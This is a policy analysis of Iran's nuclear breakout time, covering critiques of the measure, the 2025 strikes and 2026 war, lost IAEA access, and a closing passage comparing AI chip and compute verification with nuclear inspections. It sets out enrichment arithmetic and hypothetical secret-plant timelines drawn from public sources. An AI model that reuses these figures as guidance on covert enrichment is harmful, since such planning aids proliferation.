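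Three years later, Iran Watch estimated that Iran could enrich enough uranium for five weapons in about a week and for eight in less than two weeks. By that estimate, the time for five had fallen from six months to about a week, while the official estimate for one had hardly changed. The two timetables are not strictly comparable, because Iran Watch used an ideal calculation and assumed only 20 kg of weapons-grade uranium per weapon. But the difference in method explains little of the drop. With a full significant quantity for each weapon, five would take 630 SWU, or about five days at Iran Watch's figure for Iran's capacity. Even with two weeks added for set-up, the total is less than three weeks.

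The new count of weapons depends heavily on how much uranium each is assumed to need, and it is easy to get wrong. Iran Watch wrote that Iran's 60 percent uranium was enough for up to eight weapons, which matches the 274.8 kg Iran had in February 2025. But it quoted the May figure of 408.6 kg, which was enough for twelve weapons by its own assumption of 33.6 kg each. By the IAEA's yardstick of about 42 kg each, that was enough for nine.

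Israel attacked on 13 June. The IAEA later estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent that day, in about 650 kg of hexafluoride. This was enough for ten weapons by the IAEA's yardstick, or thirteen by Iran Watch's. Inspectors had last visited Fordow on 10 June and the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June. The agency estimated the growth since mid-May, 32.3 kg, from the inspectors' findings, information from Iran and the plants' past production rates.

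## What a breakout time near zero did not show

From the spring of 2022 until Israel attacked in June 2025, Iran could have made enough material for a weapon within a few weeks. As far as anyone outside Iran knows, it never built a bomb. That is consistent with the estimates, which measured what Iran could do. But politicians often treated a short breakout time as a sign that a bomb was near, and critics of the measure had explained for years why it might not be.

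Three years of restraint by one government are not enough to show why it held back. Iran's leaders may not have wanted a bomb, or they may have wanted one but expected an attack if they tried to build it. Still, some of the critics' objections fit those years better than others.

### One bomb or several

In February 2015 the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) argued, like the Wisconsin Project, that rushing to build a single weapon would gain Iran very little, since a test would use the weapon up and an untested one would convince nobody. FPRI therefore distinguished "nominal" breakout time, the usual figure, from "effective" breakout time, the time a state needs to get enough material to be reasonably sure of ending up with a usable weapon. Two bombs' worth of material would be enough only if the test succeeded, and by FPRI's count North Korea had failed twice in a row. The Arms Control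 Association added in 2020 that building several weapons would take longer and give other governments a better chance to notice and intervene.

Under the deal's limits, breakout time depended heavily on the number of weapons. The Council for a Livable World, an American arms control group, said that raising the threshold to two bombs would double the breakout time. The separative work equation gives slightly more than double. At 0.85 SWU per machine, the permitted IR-1s would have needed about 12 months to produce enough material for one weapon and 27 months for two, because the second weapon's material would have had to be made entirely from natural uranium.

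By May 2025, Iran had so much 60 percent uranium and so many centrifuges that enriching enough for one weapon would have taken about a day, and enough for three about three days, after the same set-up time. If Iran had been holding back because a single untested bomb would leave it in a weak position, that reason should have faded as its stock grew. Iran Watch also notes that Iran could use 60 percent uranium in a gun-type weapon like the Hiroshima bomb, which would not require testing but would be heavier and larger than an implosion weapon.

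FPRI's objection was therefore sound in 2015 but much weaker ten years later. Analysts could also address it easily by calculating the time needed for more weapons, and several did.

### From material to a weapon

In February 2021 Secretary of State Antony Blinken said Iran could be weeks away from having enough material for a bomb. A few days later the head of Israeli military intelligence, Tamir Hayman, said Iran would need two years to build a bomb. Both could have been right, because Blinken was estimating only the time to get the material, but Al-Monitor (2021) described the two estimates as a duel between the two governments.

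Estimates of how long Iran would need to build a weapon varied much more than estimates of breakout time:

- **Two years.** Hayman repeated this figure shortly before he retired, and said Iran had made progress only in enrichment, according to Janes' *Israeli military intelligence chief says Iran still two years from nuclear weapon*. Amos Yadlin, an earlier head of Israeli military intelligence, and the nuclear specialist Ephraim Asculai had already called the estimate "fairly optimistic" (Yadlin and Asculai (2021), in *How Close is Iran to a Nuclear Bomb?*).
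- **One year.** US intelligence agencies gave this figure in 2015, and a State Department official repeated it in April 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service. The official said it allowed for gaps in Iran's knowledge and the fastest reasonable way to fill them.
- **Several months.** General Mark Milley told Congress this in March 2023 without explaining his assumptions. Other Western officials were still saying a year or more, as Norman and Gordon (2023), in *Iran Could Produce Nuclear Weapon in Several Months*, reported.
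- **Six months.** Albright (2024), in *How quickly could Iran make nuclear weapons today?*, gave this figure for a crude weapon that Iran could not put on a missile.
- **A few months instead of one to two years.** US intelligence believed that an older, bulkier design might save Iran this much time, according to Sanger and Barnes (2025), in *Iran Is Developing Plans for Faster, Cruder Weapon, U.S. Concludes*.
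- **Fifteen days.** Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, gave this figure for a crude device, while US intelligence thought a deliverable weapon would take at least three months. Both are in CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from a Washington think tank.

The estimators disagreed mostly about how good the weapon had to be and how much of the work Iran had already done. Mossad's estimate of 15 days is within the one to three weeks that the IAEA allows for turning an HEU compound into finished metal parts. That leaves almost no time to develop anything else, but it is possible if everything else is ready. The Institute for Science and International Security, replying to an article that doubted Iran's readiness, pointed out that China assembled its first nuclear device within weeks of having enough weapons-grade uranium.

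#### Why breakout time still mattered

In 2015 the US agencies assumed that Iran would enrich the uranium and do the weapons work at the same time. Each would take a year, so the first bomb would also take about a year. If weaponization took a year throughout, the soonest Iran could have built a bomb was about a year away both in 2013, when its breakout time was two to three months, and in 2022, when its breakout time was a week or two. On these assumptions, the deal lengthened breakout time at least fourfold but did not delay the first possible bomb.

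The deal did change how much of that year other governments could observe. With a breakout time of twelve months, Iran would have had to start misusing its declared plants at about the time it began the weapons work. If breakout took only a week, Iran could spend most of the year on work that is easy to hide and enrich the uranium at the end.

Albright described how this might happen in a six-month program. Iran could leave its uranium under inspection until the fourth month, then move it and delay the inspectors for a few weeks by inventing a fire or an accident. Other governments would have less than two months to respond. He cited Iraq as a precedent for hidden weapons work. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Saddam Hussein ordered a crash program to build a bomb, and the allies unknowingly ended it with their air campaign of January 1991.

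The best defense of breakout time as a planning measure is that producing fissile material is usually the hardest part of making a bomb and the easiest for outsiders to observe. The Arms Control Association, which criticized the measure, agreed that the later steps were easier to hide and harder to quantify. A cautious planner can therefore assume that the hidden work is already finished and ask how much warning the visible work would give.

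That assumption was probably too pessimistic about Iran. CSIS describes reports that US and Israeli intelligence had noticed Iranian computer modeling, work with plastic explosives and experiments in detonating explosives at several points at once. In August 2024 a spokesperson for US intelligence said the agencies could detect an Iranian effort to build a weapon. That October Israel destroyed a building at Parchin, a military complex, where it suspected explosives research. But nobody outside Iran can tell how much US and Israeli intelligence missed, and a government that relied on detecting the weapons work would have had little time left if it failed to do so.

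### Secret plants

Breakout estimates are based on declared plants. The National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), a joint estimate by the US intelligence agencies, judged with moderate confidence that Iran would probably make uranium for weapons at covert sites instead. Crisis Group called it a "misguided assumption" that Iran would break out at monitored plants.

James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, made the fullest argument in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?* (2014). He listed the six countries that the IAEA had found in violation of their commitments: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. All six had hidden nuclear work rather than openly diverting declared material while inspectors were watching. Acton wanted the United States to make concessions on centrifuge numbers in return for better access for inspectors. They might, for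 example, take environmental samples anywhere open to the public, interview scientists without minders, and track the non-nuclear materials needed to make feed for centrifuges.

North Korea does not fit this argument well. It hid nuclear work, but in December 2002 it expelled the inspectors and then extracted plutonium from spent fuel they had been monitoring. The way it got its first bombs was therefore much closer to a breakout than to a sneak-out.

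Limits on declared uranium also make sneak-out harder. A single hidden cascade of 174 IR-6 centrifuges could produce a significant quantity in about 40 days from diverted 60 percent uranium, but it would need about 21 months from 3.5 percent uranium and nearly five years from natural uranium. A state with little enriched uranium to divert from its declared stocks needs a much larger secret plant or much more time, and either makes discovery more likely.

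Analysts disagree about how likely foreign intelligence agencies were to find a secret plant in Iran. A brief from Brandeis University argued that foreign spies had penetrated Iran's program so thoroughly that they would very probably find such a plant before it started up. Eisenstadt (2015), in *Deterring an Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, was less confident. He thought US intelligence was good at discovering that a secret program existed, but had often failed to locate key facilities or judge how far the program had advanced.

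Between 2021 and 2025, Iran shortened its breakout time at plants that inspectors visited, and neither the IAEA nor the US government has publicly described evidence of secret enrichment in that period. To that extent, analysts were right to watch Natanz and Fordow. But the prediction was about where Iran would make material for a bomb once it had decided to build one, and there is no sign that it made that decision.

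### US judgments of Iran's intentions

In 2005 the US intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. Two years later they concluded, also with high confidence, that Iran had halted its weapons program in the fall of 2003. They had only moderate confidence that it had not restarted the program by mid-2007, and they thought it was at least keeping the option open. They inferred that Iran's leaders weighed costs and benefits and might respond to pressure.

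A footnote to the 2007 estimate defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design, weaponization and secret work on uranium. This definition excluded Iran's declared enrichment, which was the main target of UN sanctions. Phillips (2008) argued in a Heritage Foundation paper, *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, that it left out the most important part of the threat. Treverton (2013) partly agreed in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, a case study for the agency. He thought the estimate should have opened with a warning about what it did not cover, but found that its main conclusion had held up. A June 2007 draft had largely repeated the 2005 judgment, but new intelligence then made the analysts reconsider.

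Each year from 2019, US intelligence reports included a standard sentence saying that Iran was not doing the main work needed to make "a testable nuclear device". The annual threat assessment of early 2024 still had it. In July 2024, *Iran's Nuclear Weapons Capability and Terrorism Monitoring Act of 2022* (2024), a report to Congress by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, omitted the sentence. It said instead that Iran had taken steps that "better position it to produce a nuclear device" should it decide to build one.

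*U.S. Intelligence Assessment Drops Claim That Iran 'Not Currently Undertaking' Nuclear Weapons* (2024), from FDD, a think tank that favors a hard line on Iran, took the change to mean that the agencies no longer believed Iran had paused its weapons work. That reading goes too far. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, had used similar wording in 2012, when he told Congress that Iran was developing capabilities that "better position it" to make nuclear weapons. In October 2024, CIA director William Burns said he had seen no evidence that Iran's leader had reversed the 2003 decision, according to Dawn's *US still believes Iran has not decided to build a nuclear weapon* (2024).

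The omission still mattered. VOA (2024) linked it to press reports that US and Israeli officials were worried about Iranian computer modeling and research on metals. The agencies' next firm assessment, in a report reprinted in The Iran Primer's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Advances*, was that Iran was "not building a nuclear weapon" as of 26 September 2024. This ruled out less than the old sentence had, because a state can do a good deal of design work without building anything.

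In March 2025, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard told senators that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had not authorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003. She also said Iran's stock of enriched uranium was "unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons", according to Jewish Insider.

Breakout time had fallen from about a year to about a week since 2018, while the agencies' basic judgment of Iran's intentions had not changed. Anyone who used breakout time to predict a decision to build a weapon would have been wrong for years. But capability and intent were still somewhat connected. The late 2024 report warned that public debate in Iran about the value of nuclear weapons might strengthen those who wanted to build them. It also said Iran's leaders knew that their ability to enrich quickly made their threats more believable.

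Judgments of intent can also be mistaken, as the agencies' errors about Iraq in 2002 showed, and leaders can change their minds. A government that misjudges a rival with a breakout time of a year may have months to discover its error, but if the breakout time is a week, it has to be right from the start. A short breakout time is therefore a reason to worry more about intent, even though it is poor evidence of intent.

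### Did public countdowns encourage military action?

A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in 2021 that breakout time had been "a useful metric" for setting negotiating goals. A cautious estimate mainly leads to stricter demands in negotiations, but it can sound like a deadline when used in public. The Arms Control Association warned in 2020 that such estimates create the impression that a state must be stopped before it has enough material for one weapon, and that governments might use this to justify a strike. A strike could then persuade the state that it needed a bomb.

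Politicians used short breakout estimates to argue for opposite policies. At the UN in September 2012, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu warned that Iran would soon be months or perhaps weeks from enough uranium for its first bomb. According to The Conversation, Israel's own intelligence services assessed at the time that Iran was not doing the work needed to produce weapons, and they and the military were holding Netanyahu back from air strikes. The Obama administration used its own estimate of two months to argue for a deal, and FPRI complained that this figure made almost any deal look attractive. *Timing bombs and the temporal dynamics of Iranian nuclear security* (Beasley and Mehvar, 2024) treats breakout time as something governments constructed and then used to pursue their own aims.

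Longer estimates of the time Iran needed to build a weapon could discourage an attack. After Iran had begun enriching to 60 percent, senior Israeli sources told The Jerusalem Post that Israel was unlikely to launch a large strike even to stop Iran from reaching 90 percent. They were counting on international pressure and on the two years they thought Iran would need to master detonation and delivery. Albright thought Iran would need less time, so in 2024 he advised the United States to help Israel prepare to strike at short notice.

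FPRI argued in 2015 that a short breakout time might even deter Iran from dashing for a bomb, because Iran would know that other governments had time to respond only with force. Iran did not make a dash in the three years when its breakout time was shortest. This fits that argument, but it fits equally well with the US judgment that Iran had not decided to build a bomb.

The dates do not suggest that short breakout estimates alone caused the attack of June 2025. US officials had been estimating one or two weeks since March 2022, and Israel's case for attacking also relied on reports of weapons work. The estimates probably made an attack easier to defend in public, but leaders could justify one without them. When the United States and Israel went to war again in February 2026, President Trump gave Iran's nuclear program as one of his reasons, although US intelligence had found no effort to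 rebuild Iran's enrichment plants, according to Business Recorder.

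## June 2025 to December 2026: strikes, war and an unverified stockpile

### The 12-day campaign

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement, because it had not cooperated over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. That day Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit it the next day. The agency cancelled the visit because Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the attacks ended on 24 June.

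The campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, two at Natanz and one at Fordow, according to *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026). The IAEA lists four other affected facilities that had held nuclear material, all at Isfahan, including the plant that converted uranium to hexafluoride. Iran Watch, the Wisconsin Project's website, reports that the strikes also damaged buildings where Iran had made or planned to make uranium metal. Israel also killed several senior scientists who had worked on weapons-related research. Thirteen other declared facilities, including the Bushehr power reactor, were undamaged.

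Israel and the United States said they attacked because Iran was too close to being able to build a bomb. The IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons program. Both could be right, because a country can get that close without organized work on a bomb.

Breakout estimates had been very short since 2022, so to justify attacking specifically in June 2025, the attackers needed evidence that Iran was about to use its capacity. The IAEA had found none, but although its inspectors could visit all of Iran's declared sites, since 2021 they had had little access to undeclared sites where engineers might design a weapon.

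Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, objected on the first day of the attacks, reminding the agency's board that its member states had declared armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities a violation of the UN Charter.

### Inspections stop and UN sanctions return

The IAEA (2025) says it halted its inspections when the bombing began, for safety reasons and with Iran's agreement. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the agency reminded Iran at the end of July that it aims to detect the diversion of HEU within a month, so a check of Iran's stock was already overdue.

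Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback at the end of August, starting a 30-day countdown. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspectors would return to all declared facilities, including the bombed ones. The agreement did not stop snapback, and on 28 September six earlier Security Council resolutions came back into force. They require Iran to suspend all enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water work.

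Snapback worked as intended, since Russia and China could not block it. But Iran called the restored resolutions "null and void", and the IAEA could not check whether Iran was obeying them. In October and November inspectors made ten visits to undamaged facilities in Tehran and at Bushehr. Iran never let them into the bombed sites and never reported what had happened to the uranium there.

On 20 November the board passed a resolution demanding full information about the uranium and the centrifuges, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement the same day. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* quotes Araghchi as saying that the resolution had "disrupted the process of interactions and cooperation". But according to the IAEA, Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement before then.

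### The 2026 war and the June memorandum

The United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, and Grossi attended to advise on verification. Technical talks in Vienna were to follow the next week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil and gas, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports.

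The new attacks damaged the nuclear sites much less than those of 2025 did. In satellite images, the IAEA saw damage to the entrance buildings of the main Natanz plant, to a structure 350 meters from the Bushehr reactor, and to the heavy-water production plant near Arak. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, a Reuters report of 19 November carried by The Jerusalem Post, says there had been no major strikes on nuclear sites since June 2025.

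The April ceasefire was fragile. In early June Iranian drones heavily damaged a terminal at Kuwait's main airport during an exchange of attacks with the United States, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). Two weeks later President Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum of understanding. Its uranium terms are in Axios' *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026):

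- **Weapons:** Iran reaffirmed that it "shall not procure or develop nuclear weapons".
- **Existing stock:** the two sides would agree on a mechanism for dealing with Iran's enriched uranium. The minimum was dilution on site under IAEA supervision.
- **Enrichment:** they would discuss it in the talks on a final deal.

In return, Davenport reports, the United States committed to ending all its sanctions, but not immediately. US officials said the memorandum would waive sanctions without permanently ending them (AP, *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum*, 2026). One official said Iran had conceded that it "wouldn't get any money unless they performed" (quoted in *Trump, Pezeshkian Sign Deal Aimed At Ending Iran War*).

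Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Iran just basically put its wish list into this’*, objected that the memorandum postponed the limits on enrichment and stockpiling. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* was more positive because diluting the HEU to below 5 percent would remove the near-term risk from that material.

The separative work equation supports the Arms Control Association on this point. Diluting 440.9 kg of 60 percent uranium to 5 percent would take about 5.7 tonnes of natural uranium and produce about 6.1 tonnes of LEU. Iran could enrich that LEU again, but making weapons-grade uranium from it takes more than ten times as much separative work as making it from 60 percent material. The critics were right that dilution would be a one-time gain, because without a limit on enrichment Iran could eventually rebuild the stock.

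Sources disagree about whether the memorandum ended the war. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) says it ended the war in June, but also describes a letter that Vice President JD Vance sent to Tehran in the autumn, proposing direct talks on ending the war. Reuters wrote in October of a "seven-month war", and in November that the United States had been at war with Iran for nine months. Iran's government also treats the war as unfinished. The memorandum was a pledge to end the war, and later fighting undermined it.

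### Deadlock in the autumn of 2026

The 60 days set aside for negotiations ran out in August without a deal. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. China, Russia and Niger voted against, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Western governments that proposed the resolution called it a procedural step that the agency's statute had required since the finding of June 2025 (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026).

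The vote was unlikely to lead to new UN penalties, because Russia or China could veto them.

On 6 October Vance said that Iran should do "something meaningful on their enrichment capacity" to show that it did not want a bomb. Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Washington had dropped its demand for zero enrichment or was describing a first step. There was also no agreed baseline for measuring a cut, because Iran's known plants had been idle since June 2025 and nobody outside the country knew how many working centrifuges it still had.

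Araghchi called Vance's letter positive but said on 31 October that Iran saw "no need to meet with the Americans at this stage". The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated in November that the enriched uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Diluting it inside Iran, the minimum in the memorandum, would be compatible with that position.

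On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal, because "we've got their money … and we've got their Strait!" He told Vance to concentrate on crime in American cities. The Arms Control Association thought he was also unlikely to escalate, because he would face opposition in both parties after Republican losses in the midterm elections. But a week later Reuters reported growing speculation about new strikes.

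### What the IAEA knew in November 2026

Grossi sent the board a new report on 13 November. The findings below come from Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the Arms Control Association, and the agency's earlier reports.

- **The stockpile.** The IAEA's last figure for 60 percent uranium is its estimate for 13 June 2025, 440.9 kg, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. It cannot say how much Iran has now or where it is.
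- **The Isfahan tunnels.** Iran stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent there before the attacks. In March Grossi said the agency believed that a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was still in the tunnels. Satellite images show regular vehicle traffic around the entrance, which the agency first reported in February.
- **The Isfahan enrichment plant.** Inspectors have never seen the plant that Iran declared the day before the attacks. The agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, and Iran has not provided its design. Diplomats have said they believe it is in the tunnel complex.
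- **Centrifuges.** The agency has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021 and cannot say how many machines Iran has.

The Arms Control Association presumes that the IAEA is worried about Iran moving uranium through the tunnels to the enrichment plant. The truck traffic is weak evidence of that, because satellite images don't show what the trucks are carrying. It is still a good reason to send inspectors, and the IAEA asked Iran to let them in as soon as possible.

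Inspectors visited only Bushehr in the quarter before the November board meeting. They had no access to Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz. On 16 November Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi said inspectors would stay out of the bombed sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. The day before, Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former adviser to the supreme leader, had said that Iran might enrich to 90 percent for nuclear propulsion. Stephen N R notes in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that this was not an official decision, and that no verified evidence shows that Iran has used the gap in inspections to advance toward a bomb.

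### Breakout without known stocks, machines or sites

Until June 2025, the IAEA's reports gave analysts the size of Iran's enriched uranium stock and the number of installed centrifuges. Now the stock figure is old, there is no centrifuge figure, and no enrichment plant is known to be operating. Breakout time is usually defined for known plants and stocks, so nobody can now calculate it for Iran, and the main danger is sneak-out.

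Analysts can still assume that Iran has recovered a certain amount of uranium and installed a certain number of centrifuges, then calculate how long enrichment would take. The result does not indicate how likely those assumptions are, so the shortest time in a set of scenarios is not a forecast.

The start date is unknown as well. Before the strikes, if Iran had removed its 60 percent uranium, weekly inspections would soon have revealed it. Since then, Iran could have moved the material at any time, and only satellites or spies could have detected it. Iran could also have prepared a plant before moving the material.

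### The Wisconsin Project's scenarios

After the 2025 strikes, the Wisconsin Project calculated how long Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for five weapons at secret plants of several sizes. The table gives the results from Iran Watch.

| Secret plant | From 60 percent uranium | From 5 percent uranium | From natural uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,132 centrifuges | 15 days | 5 months | 16 months |
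| Two plants of 1,044 each | 23 days | 8 months | 2 years 1 month |
| 1,566 centrifuges | 29 days | 10 months | 2 years 9 months |
| 1,044 centrifuges | 45 days | 15.5 months | 4 years 2.5 months |

The largest plant would have 1,392 IR-2ms and 1,044 IR-4s at 4 SWU a year each, and 696 IR-6s at 6.6 SWU, for a total of about 14,300 SWU a year, or 39 a day. Each weapon would need 20 kg of 90 percent uranium, including losses, so Iran would have to make 100 kg for five weapons. Starting from 60 percent material, this takes 560 SWU, which the plant could deliver in 15 days. It takes about 6,000 SWU from 5 percent material and 19,500 from natural uranium.

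Some of these assumptions lengthen the estimated times and others shorten them. The IAEA describes the stock as enriched "up to" 60 percent, so the Wisconsin Project assumed an average of 54 percent, which adds about a quarter to the work. Assuming a full significant quantity for each weapon, instead of 20 kg, would raise the shortest time in the table from 15 days to 20. The times also assume perfect cascades and exclude the time needed to build the plant, install the centrifuges and prepare them to run, which could be much longer than 15 days.

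#### How much uranium Iran would have to recover

Making the material for five weapons would take 167 kg of the 60 percent uranium, less than two fifths of what Iran had on 13 June 2025. Bombing could therefore bury or destroy half the stock without lengthening the times in the first column. If Iran could recover only enough 60 percent uranium for two weapons and had to use 5 percent uranium for the other three, the largest plant would need a little over three months.

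The 60 percent uranium also makes a small plant practical. A small plant is easier to hide, and the Wisconsin Project estimates that a thousand centrifuges would fit into the area of two and a half basketball courts. But a small plant takes longer to enrich the uranium, and every additional month gives an informant or a careless mistake another chance to reveal the plant. Using 1,044 centrifuges instead of 3,132 adds only a month if Iran starts from 60 percent material, but more than ten months if it starts from 5 percent.

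Natural uranium is the least likely starting point. Iran would need more than 22 tonnes of it and would have to convert any that was not already hexafluoride. The strikes heavily damaged its declared conversion plant, so Iran would have to build a replacement or use a secret plant, and inspectors or intelligence agencies might discover either one.

#### Where the centrifuges might come from

At the end of May 2025, Iran had 3,930 advanced centrifuges installed but not running. The Wisconsin Project thought some might have survived, because bomb shock or a sudden loss of power harms spinning machines more than idle ones. To build the largest plant with the assumed mix of centrifuges, Iran would have to salvage almost every idle IR-2m and IR-6. Spare IR-4s could replace some of them, but the plant would still be hard to build.

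Iran could build the smallest plant without salvaging any centrifuges if it had secretly kept some new ones. It installed at least 13,345 advanced centrifuges at declared sites between February 2021 and May 2025. If it made 10 percent more than that and hid the extra machines, it would have about 1,330 of them, including enough of each model for a plant of 1,044. The 10 percent figure is an illustration, and nobody outside Iran can confirm it or rule it out.

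### What force achieved and what it cost

The strikes stopped enrichment at Iran's known plants. In May 2025 Iran's running centrifuges could deliver about 47,000 SWU a year, more than three times the output of the largest secret plant in the table. Iranian officials have said that the country no longer enriches uranium because of the damage. Even with weapons-grade uranium, Iran would have to replace damaged equipment for making uranium metal and work without some of its most experienced scientists. Iran Watch adds that rebuilding would be risky because Iran's air defenses are weak and Israeli intelligence had thoroughly penetrated its nuclear program.

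Trump said on 4 November 2026 that he would bomb Iran again "because long term, it's the only answer". A supporter of the strikes could also argue that the inspections no longer gave much warning, since Iran could have completed a breakout between two visits.

The visits were more useful than this argument implies. Inspectors knew where nearly all the 60 percent uranium was, which made it much harder to supply a secret plant. The strikes damaged the plants where Iran could have made a dash, but inspectors then lost their best way of detecting a sneak-out. The Wisconsin Project concluded that Iran was now more likely than ever to enrich uranium for weapons at secret sites.

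#### Who is responsible for the lost inspections

Iran blames the attackers. In November 2026 its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state media report *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (Press TV, 2026). The government also told IAEA members that the United States sits on the agency's board and might use inspectors' findings to choose targets. The government pointed out that Washington was offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program.

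The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that Iran was "stonewalling". They cited Grossi's view that Iran had no technical reason to keep inspectors out. Grossi had told Iran in February that it could not make its safeguards obligations conditional on the removal of threats.

Iran has refused even to report on the uranium or provide the design of the Isfahan plant, although the IAEA offered to examine the design in Tehran. Fear of another attack does not explain these refusals, though it was reasonable, since the United States and Israel attacked two days after a round of negotiations. Iran had also begun restricting inspections in 2021, long before the strikes. The attacks ended the inspections, and Iran chose to keep the bombed sites closed for the next year and a half.

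#### The cost to a future agreement

The loss of knowledge would make any agreement harder to verify. Former officials told Furlong, in *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*, that the extent of inspectors' access will be crucial. To supervise dilution, the IAEA would first have to find the uranium and compare it with the estimate of 440.9 kg. Some containers may be under rubble or broken open, so the amounts might not match even if Iran cooperated fully. A shortfall of 42 kg, less than a tenth of the stock, would be enough for one weapon, and inspectors might be unable to tell whether the bombs had destroyed the missing uranium or Iran had hidden it.

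## 2023 to 2025: what an AI agreement would have to count

Estimates of Iran's breakout time relied on things that inspectors could count or weigh. An agreement to limit advanced AI would also need something to measure, and researchers have focused mainly on the specialized chips that companies use to train AI models.

### Lessons from nuclear inspections

People had compared AI with nuclear weapons for years, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no earlier work that examined inspection closely. Baker reviewed agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, US arms limits with the Soviet Union and Russia, and nuclear test bans. In each group, the strongest inspection system in wide use had no known major failure, while weaker predecessors had several. No state had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under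 the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, but several had built secret facilities that those safeguards missed. Iraq ran part of its program in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. After this came to light in 1991, governments drew up the Additional Protocol.

Baker was cautiously optimistic about agreements on AI training that needs thousands of specialized chips. Data-center operators would worry about spies, but nuclear agreements had dealt with similar worries. Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. To prepare for an AI agreement, Baker thought, engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check what a chip is doing without exposing its data. Governments would also have to set up a limited inspection system early, since every strong nuclear inspection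 system had grown out of a weaker one.

Iran's record since then adds a warning, because better instruments would not have stopped its government from shutting inspectors out.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) had identified 43 works by August 2025 that drew lessons for AI from nuclear history. One revived the Acheson-Lilienthal Report's idea of international control. Another argued that rivals would distrust any AI agreement that locked in one country's lead, just as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Critics of the comparison objected that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies are developing it, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz replied that the comparison can be useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ, because it helps show when a successful nuclear policy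 would fail for AI.

### Matching the terms

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. An appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likens training to uranium enrichment and borrows the term "breakout time". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also makes the comparison, matching chips with uranium because both are hard to produce and governments could regulate them.

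In a breakout estimate, however, chips are more like centrifuges. Neither is used up as it runs, and a state with twice as many of either can finish in about half the time. The counterpart of separative work is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

The table applies this logic to the other terms. "Extension" marks parallels that go beyond the published comparison of training with enrichment. The last row also draws on a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

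| In an Iranian breakout estimate | In an AI agreement | Origin of the parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | AI chips | Extension |
| SWU per machine per year | Calculations per chip per second | Extension |
| Enrichment | Training | *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* |
| Separative work for one weapon | Training compute for one dangerous model | Extension |
| Stock of enriched uranium | Stored weights of existing models | Extension |
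| Significant quantity | A level of capability that governments agree is dangerous | Extension |
| Breakout time | Time from the start of an attempt to build superintelligence until it succeeds | *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* for the term; Scher and colleagues for this definition |

Iran's breakout time left out weaponization, but the definition in the draft treaty runs until the dangerous system exists, so it includes every step.

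### An example with 10,000 chips

Suppose a government has 10,000 chips and wants to train a model that requires 10^26 FLOP. Each chip can do 10^15 calculations a second, about the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40 percent of that speed:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

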